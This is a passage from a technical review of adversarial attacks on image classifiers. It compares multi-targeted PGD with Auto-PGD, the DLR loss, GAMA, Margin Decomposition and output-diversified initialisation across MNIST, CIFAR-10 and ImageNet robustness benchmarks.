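They applied the measure to three adversarially trained MNIST networks: one from Mądry and colleagues, their own network of the same size, and a much smaller one. The small network was the most linear, and it was the only one on which the multi-targeted attack beat PGD with the same budget. Three CIFAR-10 networks were more linear than the MNIST ones, and the multi-targeted attack beat PGD there too. These results fit their hypothesis but are weak evidence for it, because the small MNIST network was also much easier to break than the other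 two, and MNIST differs from CIFAR-10 in many ways besides linearity.

### Do attacks on trained networks really get stuck on one class?

Mądry and colleagues had earlier found many local peaks of the loss, widely spread within the permitted set, which agrees with the picture of separate peaks. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss was convex, highest at the ends and lower in the middle, as in the V of the first example. The peaks had similar heights, but which one an attack finds can still matter, because a small difference in margin loss is enough to separate a correct answer from an error if the two values lie on either side of zero.

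Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*. They compared two attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, recording which wrong class the margin loss used at each step. The first, Auto-PGD, is a version of PGD that uses momentum and adjusts its own step size. The second, their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG), combines each new gradient with earlier search directions and so moves further between steps.

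The leading class changed at least once on only 1.36% of images under Auto-PGD, compared with 42.47% under ACG. So Auto-PGD on the margin loss nearly always pushed towards a single class throughout, much like a targeted attack aimed at whichever class leads at the start. ACG also broke 0.68% of images that Auto-PGD didn't, and on 96.14% of these the two attacks ended with different leading classes. On images that both attacks broke, the leading classes differed in only 6.18% of cases. This suggests that Auto-PGD missed the images that only ACG broke because it pushed towards the wrong class. But ACG also searches more widely, and a wider search could both find more errors and switch class more often.

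*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports a similar narrowness in an untargeted attack on Ding and colleagues' defended network. The attack, which used a rescaled margin loss, had no success with the classes "car" and "truck". A loss that adds random noise to the logits produced errors in a considerably wider range of classes. Yamamura and colleagues also got their largest improvement over Auto-PGD on this network, 6.1 percentage points with five restarts each, while most of their other improvements were below one point. Getting stuck on one class may therefore be a serious problem for a few networks and a minor one for most.

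These attacks vary the class within a run, whereas a multi-targeted attack varies it between runs. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes both as ways to make the search's outputs more diverse, and counts ACG's ability to do so without restarts as an advantage. The multi-targeted attack has the advantage of giving every class on its list a run, while ACG may never push towards the one that is reachable.

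Holding a target fixed seems to add little by itself if the attack already uses the margin loss. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) studied black-box attacks that begin untargeted and then commit to whichever wrong class is leading. On an undefended ImageNet network, this raised the success rate of a random-search attack from 85.0% to 98.0% under cross-entropy. Under the margin loss, the rate was 98.7% whether or not the attack committed to a class. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, committing to a class made no significant difference, even when Tariolle and Yger supplied the class that the untargeted attack would eventually have reached.

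They tested only 50 images on the defended networks, and their attacks had no access to gradients, so the result may not carry over to PGD. It does fit the toy examples, where committing to the leading class would not have helped PGD, but a separate run for the class it had not aimed at did.

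## How much stronger is it in experiments, and where is it weaker?

On most defended CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy is about 0.5 to 3 percentage points lower under a multi-targeted attack than under untargeted PGD. The difference exceeds ten points on a few networks, but on MNIST the multi-targeted attack is often weaker. Most of the detailed comparisons date from 2019 and 2020, and some gave the multi-targeted attack more computation.

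### Tests with equal budgets

Gowal and colleagues attacked two public CIFAR-10 networks with up to 180,000 gradient evaluations per image. Mądry and colleagues trained one, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained the other with TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different outputs on an image and its altered version. Gowal and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network from Mądry's group, with up to 1.8 million evaluations per image.

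| Network | Limit ε | Robust accuracy, ordinary PGD | Robust accuracy, multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

Both test sets contain 10,000 images, so the multi-targeted attack broke 46 and 63 more images than PGD on the CIFAR-10 networks, and 22 fewer on the MNIST network.

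The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for the multi-targeted attack on the two Mądry networks, 44.03% and 88.36%, but these come from a combined attack that also makes runs on the margin loss and uses about 11% more computation. On MNIST, the multi-targeted attack alone was 0.01 points behind the best earlier attack, which had reached 88.42%.

The results on the TRADES network indicate how much the choice of loss matters compared with other choices. The network's public leaderboard listed 56.53% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack with standard settings. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD and ran it for 50 steps from each of 20 starting points, which lowered accuracy to 54.05%. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 180,000 evaluations lowered it by another 0.35 points, and switching to the multi-targeted attack at that larger budget lowered it by a further 0.63. So a tester with a badly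 tuned PGD attack would have gained most from tuning it, but once PGD was well tuned, new targets helped more than new starting points.

### Why MNIST is different

Gowal and colleagues ran a further test on the three MNIST networks whose linearity they had measured, again with ε = 0.3 and 1,000 steps per run:

| MNIST network | PGD, 180 restarts | Multi-targeted, 20 restarts per class | Multi-targeted, 180 restarts per class |
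|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The first two columns of results compare the attacks at equal compute budgets. In the last column, each target class gets as many random starts as PGD's single loss, so the multi-targeted attack takes nine times as much computation. On the two larger networks, this only brings it level with PGD. Splitting the search by class therefore adds almost nothing there, and the attack does worse than PGD at equal budgets because it has fewer starts for each loss. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks being less linear around each image.

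Tuning the multi-targeted attack as they tuned PGD might have narrowed its deficit on MNIST, which was below one point in every equal-budget test.

### How many targets are enough?

Gowal and colleagues also varied T, the number of target classes, on four CIFAR-10 networks, with 20 runs of 200 steps for each target and a matching budget for PGD. With only two targets, the multi-targeted attack was clearly stronger than PGD on three of the networks. On the fourth, from Mądry and colleagues, it needed more targets to gain a clear advantage.

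PGD barely improved with more restarts. On CIFAR-10, a multi-targeted attack with one run per class was more effective than PGD with hundreds of restarts. This is expected if some images can be broken only from a small part of the permitted set, as in the second toy example in the previous section.

On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues tested three networks at ε = 16/255, and the multi-targeted attack was stronger on all of them when it used two or more targets. Two of the networks came from Xie and colleagues (2018), who had added "denoise" blocks to a standard design and found that this made it more robust. The network with the blocks looked more robust than the one without them under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under the multi-targeted attack.

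This is compatible with the results of Xie and colleagues, who measured resistance to attacks aimed at one randomly chosen class. A network can resist most such attacks even if each image can still be pushed into one or two wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoise blocks reduced the number of reachable classes, and PGD on the margin loss does worst when few classes are reachable. Here the weaker attack overstated both accuracies and was misleading about which defence was better.

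### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein made the largest comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks, after changing both the step rule and the loss. Their step rule, Auto-PGD, doesn't require the user to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel value across its whole permitted range, and each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. At fixed checkpoints, the attack either halves the step size or keeps it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

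Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the attack left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far. It explores the permitted set with large steps early in the run and refines the result with small ones later. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) uses a fixed schedule for a similar purpose. The step size shrinks from 2ε almost to zero, jumps back to 2ε and shrinks again.

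Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks under cross-entropy and on 37 under the margin loss. However, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size, and sometimes worse. Even in Croce and Hein's own tests, the step rule mattered less than the loss. The networks' average accuracy under Auto-PGD was within two percentage points of their average under the fixed-step version that most often did best. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to Croce and Hein's new loss lowered that average from 54.00% to 48.53%.

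### The DLR loss and its targeted form

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Write z₍₁₎ for the highest logit, z₍₂₎ for the second highest, and so on. Then

DLR loss = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The DLR loss is the margin loss divided by a denominator that cancels the scale of the logits. For the cat picture with logits (2, 1, −1), the margin loss is −1 and the denominator is 3, so the DLR loss is −1/3. Multiplying every logit by ten changes the margin loss to −10 but leaves the DLR loss at −1/3. So a defence can't weaken the attack by rescaling its logits, as it can with cross-entropy.

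The denominator uses the third-highest logit, z₍₃₎, instead of the second-highest because the numerator for a correctly classified image is z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎. Dividing by the same quantity would always give −1, leaving no gradient to follow. With z₍₃₎ in the denominator, the loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right, and an attack can raise it by bringing the top two logits closer together or by pushing the third one down.

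For a chosen wrong class t, Croce and Hein use

targeted DLR loss = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − ( z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎ ) / 2 )

Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator prevents a similar problem. The earlier picture had logits of 5.0 for cat, 3.1 for dog, 2.4 for deer, −0.5 for lorry and −1.2 for ship. If the target is deer, the third-ranked class, the loss with the original denominator would stay at −2.6 / 2.6 = −1 as long as the ranking didn't change. The new denominator is 5.0 − 0.95 = 4.05, so the loss is about −0.64 and rises as the deer logit approaches the cat logit. The formula needs at least four classes.

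*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) argues that the ordinary DLR loss should not be called untargeted, because it targets the highest-scoring wrong class. The margin loss does this too. Comparing the ordinary and targeted forms of DLR therefore mostly shows the difference between targeting whichever wrong class currently scores highest and trying each of nine classes separately.

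### Croce and Hein's comparison

Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD on the untargeted DLR loss with five random restarts, and on the targeted DLR loss once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. On the 24 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, the median difference was about 2.8 points. Seventeen differences were below 3.5 points, and the other seven ranged from 5.8 to 12.5.

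The one exception was a network by Xiao and colleagues, which had 31.27% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 32.34% under the targeted one. Its output changes abruptly as the image changes, so its gradients are a poor guide for either attack. A random search that used no gradients lowered its accuracy to 20.44%.

The pattern was again reversed on MNIST. The untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine networks and the targeted attack on two, while both reduced the remaining network's accuracy to 0%. No difference exceeded 1.5 percentage points.

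The targeted attack had the larger budget, 900 gradient evaluations per image against 500. Croce and Hein ran the cross-entropy attack both once and five times, which gives some idea of how much this could matter. Going from one run to five lowered accuracy by 0.19 points on the Mądry network, 0.76 on Ding and colleagues' network, and 2.39 on a network that Zhang and Wang trained in 2019. Four more restarts would probably have gained the untargeted attack less than that, which is too little to explain a gap of ten points but perhaps enough to explain one of half a point.

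Croce and Hein made the same comparison with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The targeted version was stronger on 29 of 32 networks, but the median difference on the same 24 CIFAR-10 networks was only about 0.4 points. This is probably because untargeted FAB already takes into account the boundary with every wrong class at each step, so it is less likely than PGD to miss a class it could reach.

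The targeted DLR attack also needed little computation. On the TRADES network, it lowered accuracy to 53.10% with 900 evaluations per image, while the multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues lowered it to 53.07% with 180,000. Most of the benefit of trying several targets seems to come from the first run towards each one, at least on CIFAR-10 and with a well-chosen step size.

### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

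An attack with a new loss and several targets can beat standard PGD because of either change. The network by Zhang and Wang shows how large both effects can be. Its authors had reported a robust accuracy of 60.6%, and Croce and Hein obtained the following figures with Auto-PGD:

| Loss | Runs per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 64.42% |
| Cross-entropy | 5 | 62.03% |
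| Margin loss | 5 | about 51.6% |
| DLR | 5 | 48.96% |
| Targeted DLR | 9, one per target | 37.29% |

With five runs each, replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered accuracy by 13.1 points, and trying nine targets lowered it by another 11.7. The total drop between the first and last rows is 27 points, more than twice what the targets contributed. Even 11.7 points may be slightly too many, because PGD with a fixed step of 2ε lowered accuracy to 46.57% on the untargeted DLR loss. Measured from there, the targets account for 9.3 points.

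The separate results for cross-entropy also change the picture for other networks. The table below adds one that Pang and colleagues (2020) trained with an alternative to cross-entropy. The untargeted attacks have five restarts and the targeted attack has nine targets:

| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | Gain over the better untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
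| Mądry and colleagues | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 0.28 |
| TRADES | 55.08% | 54.04% | 53.10% | 0.94 |
| Pang and colleagues | 55.91% | 44.56% | 43.50% | 1.06 |
| Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues | 59.86% | 62.03% | 56.27% | 3.59 |
| Ding and colleagues | 49.36% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 7.62 |
| Zhang and Wang | 62.03% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 11.67 |

In Croce and Hein's tests on the Mądry network, the targeted DLR attack beat the untargeted one by 1.75 points. But untargeted DLR was a poor baseline there, and the targeted attack beat cross-entropy by only 0.28 points. On the network of Pang and colleagues, switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR made a difference of more than 11 points, and adding targets made a difference of about one. So a large gap between a multi-targeted attack and PGD on cross-entropy doesn't by itself show that PGD had aimed at the wrong class, because the gap may come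 mostly from the loss.

The network that Ding and colleagues trained with Max-Margin Adversarial training is a clearer case for trying several targets. The DLR attacks differed by 8.52 points, and most of that difference remains when cross-entropy is the baseline. This fits the earlier finding that an untargeted attack on this network never succeeded with some of the classes.

DLR isn't reliably better than cross-entropy on newer networks either. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that can also generate images, and Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 64.46% with cross-entropy and 65.29% with DLR.

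The biggest gains from targeting were mainly on networks whose robustness their authors had overestimated. Targeting made a difference of more than five points on seven CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, and five of these had published accuracies more than 20 points above what AutoAttack later found. On those five, fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy did best with its largest step, 2ε, by more than five points. Croce and Hein think such defences make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps, so that very large steps work better as a kind of informed random search. A multi-targeted attack may help on these networks both because it tries classes that PGD ignores and because its runs follow different gradients, some of which still lead to an error.

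### Short attacks on many training methods

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, ran PGD and the multi-targeted attack on networks trained in several ways, and concluded that the networks were slightly less accurate under the multi-targeted attack. Their attacks were much shorter than those of Gowal and colleagues. PGD took ten steps in total, while the multi-targeted attack took twenty steps for each target, or 180 on a dataset with ten classes.

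Despite this advantage, the multi-targeted attack gained little on some datasets. These are the results for networks with ordinary adversarial training:

| Dataset | Limit ε | PGD | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 97.21% | 97.23% |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 82.25% | 81.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 43.51% | 42.11% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 54.17% | 49.22% |

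The differences were larger on some networks without adversarial training. Accuracy fell from 59.83% to 47.30% on an undefended MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 22.05% to 14.58% for a network trained with Qin and colleagues' method to behave linearly around each image. It fell only from 21.32% to 19.15% for a network trained to have small gradients, which therefore moved from the weaker of the two defences to the stronger.

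Ten-step PGD is a weak baseline, and part of each difference probably comes from the extra steps. The 7.5-point fall was measured on Yang and colleagues' own version of Qin and colleagues' method. When Croce and Hein tested the network that Qin and colleagues trained, targeting lowered the accuracy by only 2.6 points.

### Networks from 2025

A defence can resist untargeted PGD and still fail under a targeted attack. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* found this in networks trained with a high softmax temperature, the number that divides the logits before softmax is applied. The paper's explanation is that in these networks, the cross-entropy gradient used by untargeted PGD pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, whereas a targeted attack pushes it towards one chosen class.

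The same work reports preliminary results for combining a high temperature with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Under twenty steps of PGD, accuracy rose from 42.63% at a temperature of 1 to 49.16% at a temperature of 70. An untargeted test is weak evidence that this gain is real, because high temperatures are known to mislead untargeted PGD. A multi-targeted attack on the same networks would be more informative.

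On ImageNet, multi-targeted attacks may now have little room to improve on PGD. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* finds that fixed-step PGD typically comes within one point of the robust accuracy from RobustBench's attack ensemble. Since that ensemble includes the targeted DLR attack, trying nine targets can typically gain at most about one point over PGD on those networks. Croce and Hein found a larger gap in 2020 on an ImageNet network at ε = 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 31.4% under the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy and 27.7% under targeted DLR, although they used only 1,000 images.

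## How are multiple targets combined with other losses, starting points and features in a single attack?

A plain multi-targeted attack changes only one part of PGD, the wrong class used in the loss. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups changed the other parts: the form of the loss, the starting point of a run, and the rule that turns a gradient into a step. On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, these changes lowered robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point compared with a plain multi-targeted attack, but on four networks with unusual training methods, they lowered it by 7 to 29 points.

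### A guiding term for the early steps

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, add a term to the margin loss that acts only early in a run. Write p(x) for the list of class probabilities that the network gives an image x. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximises

L = max over j ≠ y of pⱼ(x′) − p_y(x′) + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

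The first two terms are the margin loss with probabilities in place of logits. The third is the squared distance between the network's outputs on the altered and the original image. Its weight λ starts at 50 and falls steadily to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, after which the attack maximises the margin alone.

The gradient of the third term, leaving out λ, is

2 · Σⱼ ( pⱼ(x′) − pⱼ(x) ) · ∇pⱼ(x′)

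The term gives a positive weight to any class whose probability has risen, so it pushes the outputs further in the direction they have begun to move. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum. Every weight is zero at the original image, so the term gives no direction there. GAMA instead starts from a random corner of the permitted box, with each pixel value moved up or down by the full ε.

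They illustrate the idea with a function of one variable, 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)². A search that climbs from x = −2 stops at a peak of height 1 at x = −1. There is a higher peak, of about 5.85, at x = 1.37, but the function dips to 0.65 between the two. Adding (x + 2)², the squared distance from the start, removes the dip, so the search keeps climbing past x = −1. When the added term fades, the search settles on the higher peak.

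The multi-targeted version, GAMA-MT, replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a fixed target. Sriramanan and colleagues ran it once for each of the top five targets. They compared it with a plain multi-targeted attack on five targets and with five restarts of untargeted GAMA, using 100 steps per run for all three. GAMA-MT was the strongest of the three on all ten CIFAR-10 networks. It beat the plain multi-targeted attack by an average of about 0.25 points (range 0.14 to 0.35) and untargeted GAMA by an average of about 0.23.

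The TRADES network shows how the two components overlap, because there the same work also gives a figure for PGD on the margin loss with five restarts:

| Attack on the TRADES network, 500 gradient evaluations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on the margin loss | 54.07% |
| Multi-targeted attack | 53.32% |
| GAMA | 53.17% |
| GAMA-MT | 53.09% |

Adding targets to PGD gained 0.75 points and switching to GAMA gained 0.90, but doing both gained only 0.98. The two changes therefore mostly break the same images. This makes sense if both steer the search towards a class that PGD on the margin loss would have ignored.

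The guiding term also accounts for only part of GAMA's advantage. In single runs on the TRADES network, moving the margin loss from logits to probabilities lowered accuracy from 54.19% to 53.94%, and adding the guiding term lowered it to 53.73%. The complete attack, with its corner start, lowered it to 53.29%, the largest drop of the three.

Sriramanan and colleagues found that GAMA-MT beat the other attacks by a wider margin on ImageNet, where they used the first 1,000 images, than on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. They also tried a mixed version on the TRADES network, using the GAMA loss for some of the 20 restarts and margin losses for different target classes for the others. This lowered accuracy to 53.01% with 2,000 gradient evaluations per image, compared with the 53.07% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with 180,000.

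### Imbalanced gradients

Fixing the target doesn't help if the two terms of the loss pull in opposite directions. The gradient of z_t − z_y is the sum of two gradients, one that raises the target's logit and one that lowers the true class's logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is named after cases where one gradient is much larger than the other and leads the search the wrong way.

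Here is an example with made-up numbers, which follows the pattern of one of their diagrams. There is one wrong class, t, and the attacker may change a single number by any d between −2 and 2. The logits are

z_y = 3 if d < −1, 2 − d if −1 ≤ d ≤ 1, and 1 if d > 1

z_t = −3.5 − 4d if d < −1, and −0.5d if d ≥ −1

At d = 0, the attack can lower z_y by raising d, with a slope of 1, or raise z_t by lowering d, with a slope of 0.5. The first effect is larger, so PGD raises d until it reaches 1. The loss there is −1.5 and the classifier is still right, but the classifier is wrong wherever d is below −1.625. A multi-targeted attack also fails, because with only one wrong class its loss equals the margin loss. A search that only raises z_t lowers d from every starting point and finds the error.

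Ma and colleagues' remedy, Margin Decomposition (MD), splits each run into two stages. In a run of 100 steps, the multi-targeted version, MD-MT, maximises

- z_t alone or −z_y alone for the first 20 steps, taking turns between restarts;
- z_t − z_y for the other 80 steps.

The untargeted version uses the highest wrong-class logit in place of z_t. In both versions, the step size starts at 2ε in each stage and shrinks to zero. The first stage in effect provides a starting point for the second.

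To measure the imbalance at an image, Ma and colleagues take the pixel values where the two gradients have opposite signs and group them by which gradient is larger in magnitude. They add up the magnitudes of the combined gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. For example, the gradients for three pixel values might be (3, −1, 1) for the wrong-class term and (−1, 2, 1) for the true-class term. The wrong-class gradient is larger at the first pixel value, where the combined gradient is 2, and the true-class gradient is larger at the second, where the combined gradient is 1. The third is left out because both gradients have the same sign there. The ratio is therefore 2.

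A high ratio is a reason to suspect that a test has overstated robustness, but it doesn't measure by how much. One network in their tests had a higher ratio than another but was still 11 points more robust under MD.

#### Where the imbalance comes from

Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as one cause. This method trains the network to give some probability to every wrong class instead of all of it to the right one. Training the wrong classes towards equal scores tends to flatten their gradients, so the true-class term dominates. The researchers compared networks trained with and without label smoothing. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under MD fell from 44.70% to 44.54%. In an undefended network, it raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, while accuracy under MD stayed at 0%. In both cases the apparent gain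 in robustness came from the weakness of PGD.

Standard checks for gradient masking don't detect imbalanced gradients. Ma and colleagues ran these checks on four networks with strongly imbalanced gradients. PGD beat the one-step attack, as expected, and succeeded on every image when they removed the perturbation limit. For each network they also sampled 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and found no errors. More restarts helped little. On a network called Adv-Interp, 100 restarts of 400 steps left accuracy at 70.70% on 1,000 images, compared with 45.07% under MD on the full test set.

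#### What the targets add to Margin Decomposition

Ma and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. The table shows the four with strongly imbalanced gradients, and TRADES for comparison. FeaScatter is Zhang and Wang's 2019 network, on which Croce and Hein had found a large gain from targeting.

| Network | PGD | Multi-targeted | MD | MD-MT | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
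| Adv-Interp | 73.05% | 66.30% | 45.07% | 37.54% | 37.53% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 57.51% | 39.39% | 37.03% | 38.55% |
| Sense | 60.61% | 48.40% | 39.91% | 34.87% | 35.94% |
| FeaScatter | 69.35% | 43.37% | 42.16% | 36.72% | 37.29% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.61% | 52.74% | 52.51% | 52.53% |

The PGD column uses cross-entropy, but the margin loss gave figures within 0.3 points of it on all five networks.

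On Adv-Interp, adding targets to PGD lowered accuracy by about 7 points, while switching to untargeted MD lowered it by 28, so most of the improvement on this network did not come from the targets. Adding targets to MD lowered accuracy by another 7.5 points there, and by between 2 and 5.5 points on the other three imbalanced networks. On TRADES, the targets accounted for almost all of the improvement, and MD-MT beat the plain multi-targeted attack by only 0.10 points. The gain was below half a point on 12 of the 17 networks.

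A plain multi-targeted attack can overestimate a defence's robustness. On Adv-Interp, such an attack tried all nine wrong classes and still gave a robust accuracy of 66%, which was 29 points too high.

Splitting the loss may not be what fixed the problem. The targeted DLR attack doesn't split it, yet it came within about 1.5 points of MD-MT on all four imbalanced networks and matched it on Adv-Interp. Both attacks start with steps of 2ε, whereas Ma and colleagues ran the plain multi-targeted attack with a fixed step of 0.8/255, about a tenth of ε. They also found that a large initial step clearly improved MD. Some of the 29 points probably came from the larger steps, and the plain multi-targeted attack might have done much better with Gowal and colleagues' step schedule.

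Their ablations on Adv-Interp keep the large steps, so they don't settle this, but they show that the order of MD-MT's two stages matters. Reversing the stages weakened the attack by 1.24 points, while leaving out the second weakened it by only 0.15.

### Changing the loss during a run

A multi-targeted attack changes its loss between runs, while GAMA and MD change theirs partway through a run. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) test the simplest form of switching partway through. Their attack uses one standard loss for the first half of the steps, then continues from the point it has reached with another. If the search stalls under one loss, the other may still provide a gradient to follow.

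They compared this with ordinary PGD on 25 defended networks, using 100 steps of size ε/4 and no restarts. Every run started from the original image, so the results did not depend on random starting points. On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, alternating cross-entropy with the margin loss or with DLR lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 and 1.39 points respectively, relative to the better of the two losses used alone. The gains were slightly smaller on CIFAR-100 and larger on ImageNet, at 2.08 and 2.29 points.

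The higher figure for DLR is mostly due to a weaker baseline. DLR alone did worse than the margin loss alone, but the two combinations ended within 0.1 points of each other on every CIFAR-10 network. Alternating the margin loss with DLR changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points on any network, because those two losses differ mainly in scale. Using all three losses was slightly better on average than using two, but it left fewer steps for each.

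None of these gains came from targets, because the attack never fixes a wrong class. Antoniou and colleagues didn't include a multi-targeted attack in these comparisons, but five of their networks also appear in the tests of Sriramanan and colleagues. Both groups ran attacks with five runs of 100 steps:

| CIFAR-10 network | Multi-targeted, five targets | Three alternating losses | GAMA-MT, five targets |
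|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.32% | 53.19% | 53.09% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.86% | 59.67% | 59.56% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 55.06% | 55.13% | 54.92% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 57.48% | 57.34% | 57.20% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 49.76% | 49.68% | 49.41% |

The alternating attack in this table uses MD's shrinking step sizes. It slightly beat the plain multi-targeted attack on four of the five networks, and GAMA-MT beat both on all five. The settings differ between the two papers, so gaps of a tenth of a point mean little. But varying the loss within a run seems able to replace a short list of targets on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

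Alternating losses adds no extra steps, which suits a tester who has enough compute for only one run per image. But unlike a multi-targeted attack, it may never push the image towards the reachable class. A tester can also combine the two approaches by alternating two losses aimed at the same target, as MD-MT does.

*MOS-Attack* (2025) treats choosing losses as a problem with several objectives. Its main version, MOS-8, uses eight losses, and an automated procedure looks for groups of losses that complement one another. This led to a version with three losses, which can use more computation on each.

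### Starting points that differ in the output

Restarts help only if they lead to different places, and random starting points often don't. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) drew random points from the permitted set around an image and computed a defended CIFAR-10 network's logits at each. The average distance between pairs of logit vectors was only 0.38. The network gave almost the same output at every point, even though the points were spread over the whole set.

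Their method, output diversified initialisation (ODI), spreads the starting points in the output instead. Each restart draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class and takes two gradient steps that maximise

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_C z_C

For the cat picture, the weights might be 0.3 for cat, −0.8 for dog and 0.9 for lorry. The two steps would then raise the lorry logit, lower the dog logit and raise the cat logit a little, even though cat is the true class. PGD on the margin loss then starts from the resulting image. The average distance between the logits was 6.41 with this initialisation but only 0.43 with two ordinary PGD steps, so the diversity came from the random weights rather than the extra steps.

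The loss of a multi-targeted attack is a special case of this weighted sum, with weight 1 on the target, −1 on the true class and 0 on the others. A multi-targeted attack keeps its weights for the whole run, while ODI drops its weights after two steps and then uses the margin loss to determine the class.

Tashiro and colleagues kept the total number of steps equal by taking two away from PGD. With 20 restarts, ODI lowered the accuracy of a network by Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 from 46.06% to 44.45%. It lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet network from 43.5% to 42.3%, but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points on MNIST.

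With more steps, ODI reached 44.00% on the same CIFAR-10 network using 3,000 gradient evaluations per image. The best figure from Gowal and colleagues was 44.03%, using at least 180,000. A multi-targeted attack can probably achieve much of the same reduction in evaluations, since the targeted DLR attack reached 44.28% on a Mądry network with only 900.

The MNIST result is more informative, because tuned PGD had beaten the multi-targeted attack on that dataset. ODI lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.13%, compared with 88.21% for tuned PGD, and used a little over half as many gradient evaluations.

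*Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) compares the multi-targeted attack with ODI on 12 defended CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,800 gradient evaluations per image for the multi-targeted attack and 2,000 for ODI. ODI was stronger on all 12, but only by 0.01 to 0.16 points. With about this many evaluations, ODI's random directions in the output did about as well as aiming at each wrong class in turn.

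### A learned update rule

The main subject of that work is the step rule. In place of the sign function or Adam, Yang, Dong and colleagues use a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. At each step t it computes

(g_t, h_{t+1}) = m(∇_t, h_t)

where ∇_t is the gradient of the loss, h_t is the memory and g_t is the direction in which the attack moves. The same small network handles every pixel value separately, which keeps it cheap to run and to train.

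Training rewards the recurrent network for raising the loss at every step of an attack and penalises it for straying far from the sign of the gradient. Without the penalty, the network learned more slowly and ended up weaker. An optimiser trained on one defence may do badly on another, so Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) trains on four defences at once. In each round, it adjusts the optimiser on three of them and favours changes that also raise the loss on the fourth.

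MAMA with ODI gave lower robust accuracy than the multi-targeted attack and AutoAttack on all 12 networks. The differences were small, at 0.06 to 0.23 points from the multi-targeted attack. Since the tests also included ODI with ordinary steps, one can divide the average gain:

| Change | Average fall in robust accuracy over 12 networks |
|---|---|
| From the multi-targeted attack to ODI | 0.07 points |
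| From ODI to ODI with the learned optimiser | 0.12 points |

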